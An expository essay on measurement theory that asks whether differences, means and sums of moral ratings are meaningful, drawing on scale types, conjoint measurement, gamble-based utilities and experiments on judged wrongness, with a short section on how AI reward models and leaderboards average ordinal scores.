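# Whether differences and sums of moral ratings are meaningful measurements

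## Scale types and what makes a statement about ratings meaningful

A moral rating is a number or ordered label that a person or an AI system gives to an act, an outcome or an answer to express how wrong, harmful or good it is. Psychologists collect such ratings in surveys about crimes and dilemmas, and AI developers collect them in large numbers to train and test language models. Both groups subtract one rating from another, average ratings across raters, weight them and add them up. Measurement theory, which lies between mathematics, psychology and philosophy, is the study of what must be true of the raters and the things they rate for this arithmetic to be informative.

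Suppose two raters score two answers, with higher numbers for better answers. Answer A gets a 3 from both. Answer B gets a 1 from one rater and a 4 from the other. A's mean is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A has the higher mean. If we replace the label 4 with the label 7, the labels stay in the same order and neither rater has changed their mind, but B's mean is now 4, which is higher than A's.

Under either labelling, one rater puts A above B and the other puts B above A. Which option has the higher mean depends on which rater's gap is larger. With the labels 1, 3 and 4, the rater who favours A does so by 2 points and the rater who favours B by 1, so A has the higher mean. With the labels 1, 3 and 7, the gaps are 2 and 4 points, so B does. If the labels represent only an order, the sizes of those gaps result from the form designer's choice of numbers.

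### Measurement as a mapping

Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, use a pan balance to explain the standard picture. When two objects are in separate pans, the pan that drops holds the one with the greater mass. Two objects in the same pan act as one combined object. This is true whether or not anybody has assigned numbers to the objects. To measure mass is to give each object a number so that heavier objects get larger numbers and a combined object gets the sum of the numbers for its parts. The objects and their relations form an empirical structure, the numbers with "greater than" and "plus" form a numerical structure, and an assignment of numbers that preserves the relations is a homomorphism.

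For moral ratings, the empirical structure might be a set of acts and one rater's judgments of which acts are at least as wrong as which others. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes the same treatment for AI systems, using the relation "is at least as capable as".

A representation theorem shows that numbers can represent a set of empirical facts if those facts meet certain conditions. To represent only the order of a finite list of acts, it is enough that the rater can compare any two of them and that the comparisons are transitive. Someone who finds lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than lying violates transitivity, so no three numbers can represent that person's judgments. Representing more than order, such as the size of differences, requires stronger conditions.

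A uniqueness theorem establishes how much choice of numbers remains once one assignment exists. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) illustrates this with two sentences about novelists. "Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839" has no clear meaning without a unit. The claim that the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's was 1.42 on some earlier date needs no unit, because the ratio is the same in pounds and in kilograms. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number is an admissible transformation, meaning that the new numbers represent the same facts equally well. The uniqueness theorem for weight establishes that no other transformations are admissible.

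When the facts are only about order, the choice of numbers is much wider. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a recipe for turning one person's preferences into numbers. The first option gets any positive number r. The next gets r + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first, and r/2 if not. If the person likes the second option less, it gets 0.5 when r is 1 and 5 when r is 10. The gap is half a point in one case and five points in the other, but both assignments record the same preference, so the size of the gap is a by-product of the recipe.

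### Nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. One member held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of a stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations means. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped build the loudness scale the committee argued over, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, each with its own type of scale. A scale's type is determined by its admissible transformations, which are the changes to its numbers that leave the scale as good as it was.

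A **nominal scale** uses numbers as names. Any relabelling is admissible so long as different things keep different numbers:

x′ = f(x), where f is one-to-one.

The numbers on football shirts form a nominal scale, as do the numbers in a coding scheme where lies are 1, thefts are 2 and broken promises are 3.

An **ordinal scale** represents order only. The admissible transformations are those that keep the order:

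x′ = f(x), where f is strictly increasing, so that x < y always gives f(x) < f(y).

The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which minerals scratch which others. A moral counterpart is one rater's ranking of acts from least to most wrong. Changing 4 to 7 in the example of answers A and B was a transformation of this kind.

An **interval scale** represents ratios of differences, while its unit and its zero are arbitrary:

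x′ = ax + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the temperature by a = 9/5 and adds b = 32. A wrongness scale would be an interval scale if it were a fact, for example, that the step from a white lie to shoplifting is half the step from shoplifting to assault, and if any act could be assigned zero.

A **ratio scale** has a zero that is not arbitrary, which leaves only the unit to choose:

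x′ = ax, where a is positive.

Length and mass are standard examples of ratio scales. A harm scale would also be one if its zero meant no harm and one injury could actually be three times as bad as another.

The last two moral examples are conditional because printing evenly spaced numbers on a scale doesn't make it an interval scale. Suppose people rate how strongly they agree with something from 1 to 7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, there is no initial reason to think that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal increases in strength of opinion. Suppes and Zinnes make the more general point that one can't work out a scale's type from the numbers alone, without knowing which facts they represent.

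Suppes and Zinnes compare questionnaires with kitchen scales. A cook can trust the pointer on a scale because someone has checked its readings against a proper measurement of weight. Nobody has done a similar check for many psychological tests and questionnaires. Until somebody does, the status of their readings stays unclear, though Suppes and Zinnes did not conclude that the readings are worthless, since psychologists evidently get some use out of them. Most moral rating forms also lack such a check.

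Other scale types are possible, and Narens and Luce note that Stevens gave no argument for choosing these four. They report a later theorem that partly provides one: among measurements that use all the real numbers, and that allow a rich set of relabellings without allowing too many, the only possible types are ratio, interval and one lying between them. The theorem leaves out many weaker scales, including one relevant to moral ratings, which Suppes and Zinnes call hyperordinal. This scale preserves the order of the items and the order of the gaps between them, so it permits a change from the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 to the numbers 1, 2, 5, 15. The largest gap between neighbours stays the largest, but it goes from twice the next largest (4 against 2) to more than three times as large (10 against 3). A rater would supply a scale like this if they could say, over a handful of acts, which of two steps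 in wrongness is bigger, but not how many times bigger.

### Meaningfulness as invariance

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. The claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's fails this test. If the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same readings are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. Neither scale is more correct than the other, so the claim is meaningless as it stands. The claim "A has the higher mean" in the opening case also fails the test if the ratings are ordinal.

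Comparing means is meaningful on an interval scale. If every rating x becomes ax + b, with a positive, every mean m becomes am + b, so the higher mean stays higher. If the labels 1, 3 and 4 had been interval measurements, they could be rewritten as 10, 30 and 40, and A would still have the higher mean, 30 to 25. This reasoning requires the same a and b for every rating, whichever rater gave it.

Sums are more fragile. Consider the claim that two acts together are worse than a third, x + y > z. Under an interval transformation it becomes

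(ax + b) + (ay + b) > az + b,

which simplifies to x + y + b/a > z. The leftover term b/a depends on where the zero happens to sit, and it can flip the answer. With ratings of 1, 2 and 2 the claim is true, since 1 + 2 > 2. Lower every rating by one point and it is false, since 0 + 1 is not greater than 1. The trouble comes from having two terms on one side and one on the other. With equal numbers of terms on both sides the leftovers cancel, which is why totals for groups of the same size can be compared on an interval scale just as means can.

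The table applies the test to six kinds of statement about acts P, Q, R and S.

| Statement | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: P is worse than Q | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Difference: the gap between P and Q is larger than the gap between R and S | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ratio of differences: the gap between P and Q is twice the gap between R and S | no | no | yes | yes |
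| Mean: one group of acts has a higher mean than another | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sum: P and Q together exceed R | no | no | no | yes |
| Ratio: P is twice as bad as Q | no | no | no | yes |

Suppes and Zinnes insist that the test applies to a whole statement and never to an operation by itself, so the table is not a list of permitted operations. Every mean involves addition, yet means are acceptable on an interval scale. The statement that x + y exceeds z squared also involves addition, but it fails the test even on a ratio scale.

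The arithmetic behind a meaningless statement can still be done, and statisticians have long disputed whether scale type should restrict which statistics a researcher may use. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel follows the psychologist William Rozeboom in holding that the sensible question about the result of an operation on scale values is not "whether it means anything, but what". Two of Nebel's examples show that a sum of scale values need not represent a sum of the quantities measured. On the Mohs scale, the number for diamond equals the number for topaz plus the number for gypsum, but there is no sense in which diamond is as hard as the other two minerals put together. If two systems each have a temperature of 2 degrees Celsius, the total of 4 represents the sum of their distances from the freezing point of water, not the sum of their temperatures.

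The same reading works for moral ratings. Suppose a wrongness scale is an interval scale whose designers have put the zero at a white lie. If two acts score 2 each, their total of 4 is their combined distance from a white lie. Someone who reports the 4 as the total wrongness of the two acts makes a different claim. In the opening case, B's mean of 2.5 is a true report about the labels that two people ticked on a particular form. It becomes false or empty when someone uses it to say that B is the worse answer.

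Passing the invariance test is not quite enough either. Nebel points out that ranking people by the logarithm of their height gives the same order in inches and in metres, because it is just the ranking by height, yet nobody thinks the logarithm of a person's height exists as a separate quantity. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their definition may give only a necessary condition, and Narens and Luce thought it unclear when invariance is an adequate criterion. So sums on a ratio scale are meaningful only in the limited sense that comparisons between them do not depend on the unit. Saying what the addition stands for also requires a concatenation, a non-numerical way of combining acts or harms, comparable to putting two weights in one pan.

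### What a moral rating may be a measurement of

If scale type depends on which facts the numbers represent, then the scale type of a moral rating depends on what the rating is supposed to represent. The question "how wrong was this, from 1 to 7?" doesn't specify this. A 5 might represent the rater's attitude, or how strongly they disapprove. It might be used to estimate the strength of a preference, or how much the rater would rather have one thing happen than another. Or it might be meant to measure the moral value of the act itself, which does not change with the rater.

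The attributes that moral ratings might measure can differ in structure. Disapproval plausibly has a natural zero, since a person can be entirely indifferent to an act. Strength of preference involves only differences between options, so it needs no zero point for single options. Even with data on choices, what the numbers measure is a matter of interpretation. Suppes and Zinnes observe that researchers have read the numbers they derive from paired comparisons sometimes as utility and often as the strength of a response.

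The structure of moral value depends on which moral theory is true. If acts can only be permitted or forbidden, they have two ranks with no measurable distance between them, even if people's disapproval varies by small degrees. If the badness of an outcome were just the number of people it injures, counting them would give a scale with a true zero, but people's disapproval might not rise in proportion to the count. A scale can therefore fit people's attitudes but misrepresent the acts, or the reverse. Even if a rater reliably reported being twice as angry about one lie as about another, it would not follow that the first lie was twice as wrong.

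Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* describes a chief executive who asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men's answers average 3.2 and the women's 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. This result concerns only the answers on the form, but it is easily mistaken for a finding about what the executive presumably wants to know, such as employees' attitudes or whether productive women are likely to leave within the year. Conclusions about those require further assumptions.

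A measure can preserve order and still reverse a comparison of differences. Mayo-Wilson reconstructs an argument about memory experiments, published by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus in 1978, that shows how. Suppose the probability of recalling a letter falls by 0.25 over time for one group of subjects and by 0.08 for another. We can't infer from this alone that the first group forgets faster. If recall is a suitably curved function of memory strength, memory strength could have fallen by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second, even though stronger memory always means better recall. Loftus showed that the inference is safe if recall is a linear function of memory strength. The same reversal is possible when ratings are used to measure disapproval.

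One can try to avoid the problem by denying that ratings measure a hidden quantity. Operationalists, following the physicist Percy Bridgman, held that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. Wrongness would then be whatever the rating form records, so the form could not distort it. But each procedure would also define a separate concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman accepted that length by ruler and length by timed light pulse are strictly two concepts. By the same reasoning, wrongness on a five-point form and wrongness on a slider would be two different things, so a result about one would be no evidence about the other.

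In Mayo-Wilson's more usable version of this idea, treating the measured numbers as the real object of interest is legitimate when they matter in their own right, for instance because differences between them predict something else people care about. This seems right. A company that uses ratings to predict which answers its customers will accept needs evidence that the ratings predict acceptance. But if it announces that its new model does half as much harm as the old one, it needs a ratio scale of harm.

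### Where AI developers do this arithmetic

AI developers compare, subtract, average and add ratings. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgments to give each answer to a prompt a single number. In the common design that *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes, the difference between two answers' numbers determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the usual test of a reward model checks only whether the preferred answer gets the higher number, which depends only on the order of the numbers. *CHARM* (2025), however, averages the numbers over many answers to compare whole language models. A Likert item is a question that people answer on a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, and developers routinely average the answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises public leaderboards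 for treating ordinal scores as interval data in this way, because doing so can reverse the estimated effects and more data will not correct the error. A rubric score is the sum of scores on separate criteria, each with its own points or weight. For example, a grader might award up to 5 points for accuracy and up to 3 for avoiding harm, then add them.

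## Differences: whether one act can be worse than another by a measurable amount

If a rater gives a theft a 4 and an assault a 6, the difference is 2. That 2 is an amount of wrongness only if wrongness comes in amounts, and some ordered things don't. A captain outranks a lieutenant and a lieutenant outranks a sergeant, but nobody thinks one gap in rank is a definite number of times larger than the other. Wrongness might be like rank, or like length, which does come in amounts, and the rating form looks the same in either case.

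### Whether wrongness is a quantity

The psychologist Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that his profession has mostly skipped this question. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds tests of ability, personality and attitudes, relies on models in which those attributes are quantities. He says this is an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and he knows of no research programme devoted to testing it. He calls the field pathological because its members also fail to notice that they have not tested it. He puts much of the blame on Stevens, who defined measurement so broadly that anyone who follows a rule for giving things numbers is measuring them. Under that definition, rating wrongness on a five-point form counts as measuring it, even if nobody has shown that wrongness is a quantity.

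Michell (1997), using axioms that Otto Hölder published in 1901, explains that an attribute is a quantity only if its levels stand in ratios to one another. The differences between the levels must also all be of one kind. A metre is the same amount of length whether we add it to ten metres or to a hundred. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, contrasts quantities with attributes whose levels are ordered but differ from one another in kind. He suggests prison security as a possible example, since higher walls might make one prison more secure than another, and better guards might make a third more secure still.

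Moral steps can look like this too. A theft may be worse than a broken promise because it deprives someone of property, and an assault may be worse than the theft because it injures someone's body. If those are differences in kind, there is no common unit for comparing the two steps. The philosopher Thomas Reid made this complaint in the eighteenth century, when he rebuked Francis Hutcheson, who had written formulas for the amount of virtue in an action, for "applying measures to things that properly have not quantity".

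Michell objects to operationalism because he thinks the structure of an attribute should determine which transformations of its scale are admissible, and he seems to be right. Operationalists hold that a scale's type depends on which transformations its users treat as admissible. They answer Michell that test scores form an interval scale because testers routinely rescale them linearly. By that rule, an army could turn military rank into an interval scale just by deciding to rescale its grade numbers linearly.

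Item response models support a more serious reply. These models treat the chance of a given answer as depending on where the person and the question each fall on an unobserved continuum. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued in *Why psychometrics is not pathological* that Michell's criticism applies to older test theory but largely misses these models. If a model assumes a quantity and then fits the data, the fit looks like a test of the assumption. Michell answers that test makers usually get a good fit by throwing out the questions that fit badly, and that with enough effort they could find questions to fit any model, including Louis Guttman's, which requires only an order. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* he adds that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models, and that a psychometrician could test the quantity hypothesis separately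 from a model's other assumptions. *What are we really measuring?*, a paper from August 2026, concludes that psychologists have mostly ignored Michell's critique and have not refuted it.

Another reply is the pragmatic one Alfred Binet gave about his own intelligence scale, the first of its kind. Binet thought that the scale ranked diverse intelligences without measuring an amount of anything, but that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure". A ranking is often enough. A court needs only a ranking to decide which of two offenders gets the longer sentence, though it may need more to decide how much longer the sentence should be.

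Michell goes further in his paper on Binet, saying that, as far as anyone knows, no psychological attribute is a quantity. The lack of tests doesn't support a strong conclusion either way, but it is a reason to doubt that wrongness is a quantity and to test whether it is.

Some philosophers doubt that wrongness has even a complete order. Suppose someone thinks that betraying a friend is neither worse nor less bad than polluting a river. If they considered the two equally wrong, they should judge slightly worse pollution to be worse than the betrayal. Often the person still finds neither act worse. In that case they didn't consider the original acts equally wrong, and single numbers can't represent their view, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A defender of scales can reply that the person has a complete ranking but is unsure of it.

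*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test in which the choices of all 28 participants fitted a single transitive order with some noise. This is evidence against cycles like the one involving lying, stealing and promise-breaking. But choices alone can't easily show whether a person finds two acts incomparable or equally bad, because someone who finds them incomparable and picks one at random will look much like someone who finds them equally bad.

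Even a rater who has a complete order must make further judgments to get an interval scale, such as comparisons of differences, trade-offs between two factors, or choices between gambles.

### Comparing differences directly

A researcher can show a rater two pairs of acts and ask which pair has the larger gap in wrongness, so the rater never has to produce a number. The physicist Joseph Plateau conjectured in 1872 that people can judge sensations in a similar way, telling which of two is stronger and whether the difference is great or small, but that they can't estimate the ratio.

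For these comparisons to yield an interval scale, they have to meet four conditions:

- **Order.** The rater can compare any two gaps, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Adding up.** If each of two adjoining gaps is at least as large as its counterpart elsewhere, the combined gap is at least as large as the combined counterpart.
- **Enough acts.** Whenever one gap is larger than another, some act marks off a part of the larger gap equal to the smaller one.
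- **No infinite gaps.** Enough repetitions of a small step will eventually cover any larger gap.

Researchers usually test the adding-up condition. Suppose a rater thinks that the step from a rude remark to a slap is larger than the step from a fib to a padded expense claim, and that the step from the slap to a beating is larger than the step from the padded claim to embezzlement. The condition requires the rater to judge the step from the rude remark to the beating to be larger than the step from the fib to embezzlement. If the rater disagrees, no numbers assigned to the acts will have differences that match the rater's judgments.

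When the conditions hold, the numbers come from counting equal steps. The researcher gives the rude remark 0 and the slap 1, then finds an act that is worse than the slap by as much as the slap is worse than the remark. That act gets 2, the next one at the same interval gets 3, and so on. If the beating falls between the acts numbered 7 and 8, its value is between 7 and 8, and a series with smaller steps will narrow the range. The researcher freely chooses only the starting act and the size of the first step, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary and everything else is fixed. With only a handful of acts to choose from, the researcher can't build such a series and gets the weaker hyperordinal scale, which orders the gaps without giving their ratios.

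*Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) describes tests of this method on feelings. In one study, participants saw pairs of disgusting pictures and said which was more disgusting and by how much, using six ordered labels from "just barely noticeably more" to "extremely more". The researchers treated the labels as ordinal and estimated each participant's scale from them. They then checked the comparisons against a condition slightly stronger than the adding-up condition. It requires that if the gap from a to b is at least as large as the gap from c to d, then the gap from a to c is at least as large as the gap from b to d. The share of participants who passed ranged from 71% for amusement to 97% for disappointment and pleasantness.

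This is some of the better evidence that a feeling can have measurable differences, but the test was lenient in two ways. Participants passed unless they had a statistically significant excess of violations, so a weak test would pass too many people. The researchers also worked out the order of the gaps from the graded labels. This guarantees that the order is transitive, so they could not test the order condition. Disgust at a picture also isn't a judgment of wrongness, and Reisenzein and Junge urge caution about extending the method to mental states that may not be quantities.

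Ordinary ratings did worse in the same research. Among participants whose comparisons had passed, only 44% for pleasure and 23% for disgust gave direct ratings that were a linear function of their estimated scale, allowing for error. The ratings were still fairly close, with an average correlation of 0.82 across the emotions. If moral ratings behave similarly, they will often approximate an interval scale fairly well for a group but poorly for many of its members.

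The weakest premise in this method is that raters asked to compare differences actually do so. If a rater compared ratios instead, acts with wrongness of 1, 10 and 100 would seem evenly spaced, since each is ten times the one before. The researcher would then assign them 0, 1 and 2, which are the logarithms of the real values. Testing the four conditions would not reveal the mistake, because comparing ratios of positive numbers is the same as comparing differences of their logarithms.

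### Trading off harm against intent

Conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, is a way to measure differences using only a ranking of things that vary in two factors. Narens and Luce's example is an animal's preferences among amounts of food that arrive after various delays. An act's wrongness plausibly depends on how much harm it did and on what the agent intended, so a researcher can ask people to rank every combination of the two. Michell recommends the theory for testing whether psychological attributes are quantities.

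The aim is to assign a number to each level of harm and each level of intent so that the sums reproduce the ranking. The ranking has to be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy independence. For example, if a broken arm is worse than a bruise when both result from carelessness, it must also be worse when both are deliberate. The same must hold for intent. But independence is not enough. Here is how one imaginary rater might rank nine acts, from 1 (least wrong) to 9 (most wrong).

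| Injury | Careless | Reckless | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Broken arm | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Lost eye | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Now look at two of the comparisons. The careless broken arm (3) is worse than the reckless bruise (2), and the reckless lost eye (8) is worse than the deliberate broken arm (7). If wrongness were a sum of a number for harm and a number for intent, we would have

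arm + careless > bruise + reckless

eye + reckless > arm + deliberate.

Add the two lines together. "Arm" and "reckless" appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

eye + careless > bruise + deliberate.

But the rater ranks the careless lost eye (4) below the deliberate bruise (5). No numbers can represent this ranking as a sum. The rater has violated double cancellation, a condition so called because two terms drop out. Narens and Luce state a version for acts that are exactly equal and call it the Thomsen condition.

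The rater isn't obviously mistaken. Someone may reasonably think that hurting a person on purpose is a special kind of wrong that a careless person doesn't commit, however bad the injury, but that view doesn't fit an additive scale.

If the rater swaps ranks 4 and 5, an additive scale becomes possible. We can give the injuries 0, 5 and 8 and the intentions 0, 4 and 6, and the nine sums come out in the right order. The ranking now also contains information about differences, although the rater wasn't asked to compare them. The careless broken arm is worse than the reckless bruise, so going from a bruise to a broken arm adds more than going from careless to reckless. The reckless broken arm is worse than the careless lost eye, so going from careless to reckless adds more than going from a broken arm to a lost eye. The step from a bruise to a broken arm is therefore larger than the step from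 a broken arm to a lost eye.

The ranking does not determine how much larger the first step in harm is than the second. The values 0, 99 and 102 for the injuries and 0, 98 and 100 for the intentions give the same ranking, but they make the first step 33 times the second instead of five thirds of it. To determine the ratio, a researcher needs many more levels of each factor. In the simplest version of the theory, the rater must be able to match any act by adjusting one factor, so for any deliberate injury, some careless injury must be exactly as wrong. The theory also needs a condition like the ban on infinite gaps above.

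Narens and Luce point out that matching often fails. A tone of one pitch may be louder than any tone a person can hear at another pitch. The theory still works with a weaker condition, which requires a match only where there are acts on both sides of it. But this condition doesn't help with pure accidents. If nobody was at fault, many people would say that the act wasn't wrong at all, whether it caused a bruise or a lost eye. On that view, independence fails because greater harm makes deliberate acts worse but not faultless ones.

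Rottman and Young (2019), in *Specks of Dirt and Tons of Pain*, similarly found that varying the amount involved in a transgression affected the judged wrongness of harmful acts much more than that of impure ones. If a larger amount made impure acts only slightly worse, stretching part of the rating scale might make the effects of amount and type of act add up. But if it made only harmful acts worse, independence would fail, and no relabelling of the ratings could fix that.

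Additivity is the weakest premise here, but researchers can check it. They need repeated judgments, since a tired rater can violate double cancellation by accident. They also need factors of comparable importance. If intent always decided the ranking and harm only broke ties, the two comparisons that set up the test would seldom both occur. Even if a ranking passes, the test doesn't determine whether to add or multiply the factors. Narens and Luce note that any ranking with an additive representation also has a multiplicative one, in which wrongness is harm times intent. Physicists conventionally use the multiplicative form, while social scientists use the additive one. Equal steps on an additive scale of wrongness are equal ratios on a multiplicative one.

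### Choosing between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found another way to turn an order into an interval scale, using gambles. Suppose a rater thinks a certain broken arm is exactly as bad as a 5% chance of blindness, and a lost eye is exactly as bad as a 40% chance of blindness, with no injury otherwise in each case. If no injury is rated 0 and blindness 100, the broken arm gets 5 and the lost eye gets 40. The step from the broken arm to the lost eye is then 35, seven times the step from no injury to the broken arm, and this ratio stays the same under any change of zero and unit.

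The numbers work for all gambles if the rater's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The rater must rank all gambles, and the ranking must be transitive. If one outcome lies between two others, some gamble on the outer two must be as good as the middle one. And if the rater prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference. People do break this last rule, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s, so an actual rater's choices may not fit any such scale. The method also suits outcomes better than acts. A 10% chance of a broken arm is easy to understand, but it is hard to say how a rater should judge a 10% chance of having betrayed a friend.

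Even if a rater satisfies every axiom, these numbers may not be amounts of badness. Greaves describes a long dispute over this question, centred on the economist John Harsanyi, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In the 1950s Harsanyi proved a theorem about a fixed group of people facing gambles. The theorem assumes that what is better for each person obeys expected utility theory, and that what is better overall does too. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. It follows that overall goodness can be represented as the sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Harsanyi took this to be a defence of utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of people's well-being.

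Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose a person considers breaking an arm for certain exactly as bad as a 25% chance of losing an eye. The gamble method puts the broken arm a quarter of the way from no injury to a lost eye. But perhaps a broken arm is really half as bad as a lost eye, and it is reasonable to be especially careful about the worst outcomes. The gamble number would then be the square of the actual badness, since 0.5 squared is 0.25. Both sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order but give different gaps between them, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which set measures well-being.

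Harsanyi never saw the problem. He thought that if we use these utilities to decide what is best for society, refusing to call them welfare is just camouflage. Greaves suggests that he may have been an operationalist, while Sen thought that introspection shows us directly how large differences in welfare are. She rejects both positions, because operationalism would rule out the terms "mass" and "force", which physicists can't define one at a time by separate procedures, and relying on introspection would let meaningless questions pass as deep ones.

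She suggests that the phrase "how much better" may never have had a precise meaning. She imagines a team moving cubic packages through doorways. Everyone agrees which packages are bigger, but then someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, and no if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. If "well-being" was like "big" before decision theory, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by tying it to gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility to temperature, which could only be ranked until thermometry made differences in it measurable.

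Greaves's argument is a persuasive defence of Harsanyi, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover how much worse one outcome is than another. If she is right, someone who says that the gap between a lost eye and a broken arm is seven times the gap between a broken arm and no injury is partly reporting a decision about what the words will mean. That decision is a good one when the numbers will be used in choices under risk, because those choices define them. If Sen is right instead, the numbers derived from gambles may be the wrong ones. Either way, a rater's gambles alone do not establish that wrongness or badness has gaps of a definite size.

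### Category ratings and magnitude estimates

These methods are slow, and researchers usually ask for a number instead. In category rating, people assign each act to a numbered category, say from 1 to 7, and the researcher hopes they space the categories equally. In magnitude estimation, which Stevens promoted, people say how many times as great one item is as a reference item. If the reference crime has a seriousness of 10, a crime that seems three times as serious gets 30. Stevens believed this gave a ratio scale, and the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used the method for an index of delinquency.

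Magnitude estimates often follow tidy curves. In an experiment from 1982, people judged the seriousness of 22 crimes and the severity of the punishments that go with them. Judged seriousness grew as the 0.5 power of the prison term:

seriousness = k × (prison term)^0.5,

where k depends on the unit. To double the seriousness, one has to multiply the sentence by four. If a crime goes with two years in prison, a crime twice as serious goes with eight years and a crime three times as serious with eighteen. The judged severity of the punishments grew with the prison term in the same way, so most punishments fitted the crimes when the researchers compared them in psychological units.

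The rule that doubling the seriousness takes four times the sentence holds only if a crime rated twice as serious is in fact twice as serious. If true seriousness is instead the square of the reported number, the exponent becomes 1, and doubling the seriousness takes only double the sentence. The match between crimes and punishments is more robust, because applying the same change to both sets of ratings leaves it unchanged.

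Researchers have found it hard to justify taking the reports at face value. Narens and Luce say that intuition is not enough to establish a ratio scale, and that Stevens never supplied the necessary axioms and tests. Other research suggests that people may not judge ratios and differences separately. Ratios and differences can put pairs in different orders. With values of 1, 2, 10 and 12, the ratio of 2 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 12 to 10, but the difference between 12 and 10 is larger than the difference between 2 and 1. People who could judge both would therefore order the pairs differently depending on which they were asked about. The psychologist Warren Torgerson observed in the early 1960s that people seem to give the same order for both questions, and Michael Birnbaum's later experiments supported him.

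The simplest explanation is that people make one kind of comparison and report it in whatever format the experimenter requests. Torgerson thought the data could not show whether that comparison was a ratio or a difference. Birnbaum argued that it was a difference. If Birnbaum is right, a person who calls one crime "twice as serious" as another is reporting a gap of a certain size, and "twice" is only a label for that gap. This would count against ratio scales. An interval scale would still be possible, but only if evidence other than the rankings of pairs showed that people subtract.

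Magnitude estimation may still have practical advantages. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments in which ratings on labelled scales could make a humiliating prank look at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. The explanation is that people judge relative to whatever comes to mind, just as a dog can be big for a pet but small for a mammal. The absurd results disappeared when participants made magnitude estimates against an explicit moral benchmark. The same change reversed the interpretation of a recent study of moral luck, the question of whether an act is worse when it happens to turn out badly.

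This is a strong argument against comparing ratings from people who may have different comparisons in mind, but a weaker one for ratio scales. A shared benchmark should help people rate a prank below a war crime even if the ratings show only the order of the acts, and the correct order is compatible with any spacing between them.

### How stable judged differences are

If ratings measured fixed gaps in wrongness, the gap between two acts should not depend on which one a rater sees first. *Reluctance to Downplay*, by Amanda Geiser, Ike Silver and Deborah Small, reports seven experiments with 6,075 US adults in which the gap did depend on the order. People who started with the milder act readily condemned the worse one more strongly. Those who started with the worse act separated the two less, and often condemned the milder act just as strongly.

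*Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2022), an earlier presentation of the work, reports an experiment in which 1,168 participants chose punishments from 0 to 10 for the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Those who judged Louis CK first gave him 4.9 on average and Weinstein 7.8, a gap of 2.9 points. Those who judged Weinstein first gave him 7.6 and Louis CK 5.5, a gap of 2.1. Most of the change was in the rating of Louis CK, the milder case. Silver's explanation, as reported in USC Marshall's *New Study Explores People's Reluctance to Downplay Moral Transgressions*, is that calling one offence less bad can sound like making excuses for it, which reflects badly on the speaker. Consistent with this, the asymmetry across the full set of experiments was larger for transgressions that seemed especially important to condemn.

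Comparing 2.9 with 2.1 assumes that the punishment scale is an interval scale, which is the point in question. In the same experiment, 6% of participants gave the two men identical punishments when Louis CK came first, against 17% when Weinstein came first. Whether two answers are identical doesn't depend on how the numbers are spaced, so this order effect is real even if the scale is only ordinal. The average ranking of the two men stayed the same throughout, but the size of the gap changed with the order of presentation. This weakens the case for reading the gap as a property of the two acts. It doesn't prove that wrongness lacks measurable differences, because people may have a stable view of the gap and misreport it for the sake of their reputation.

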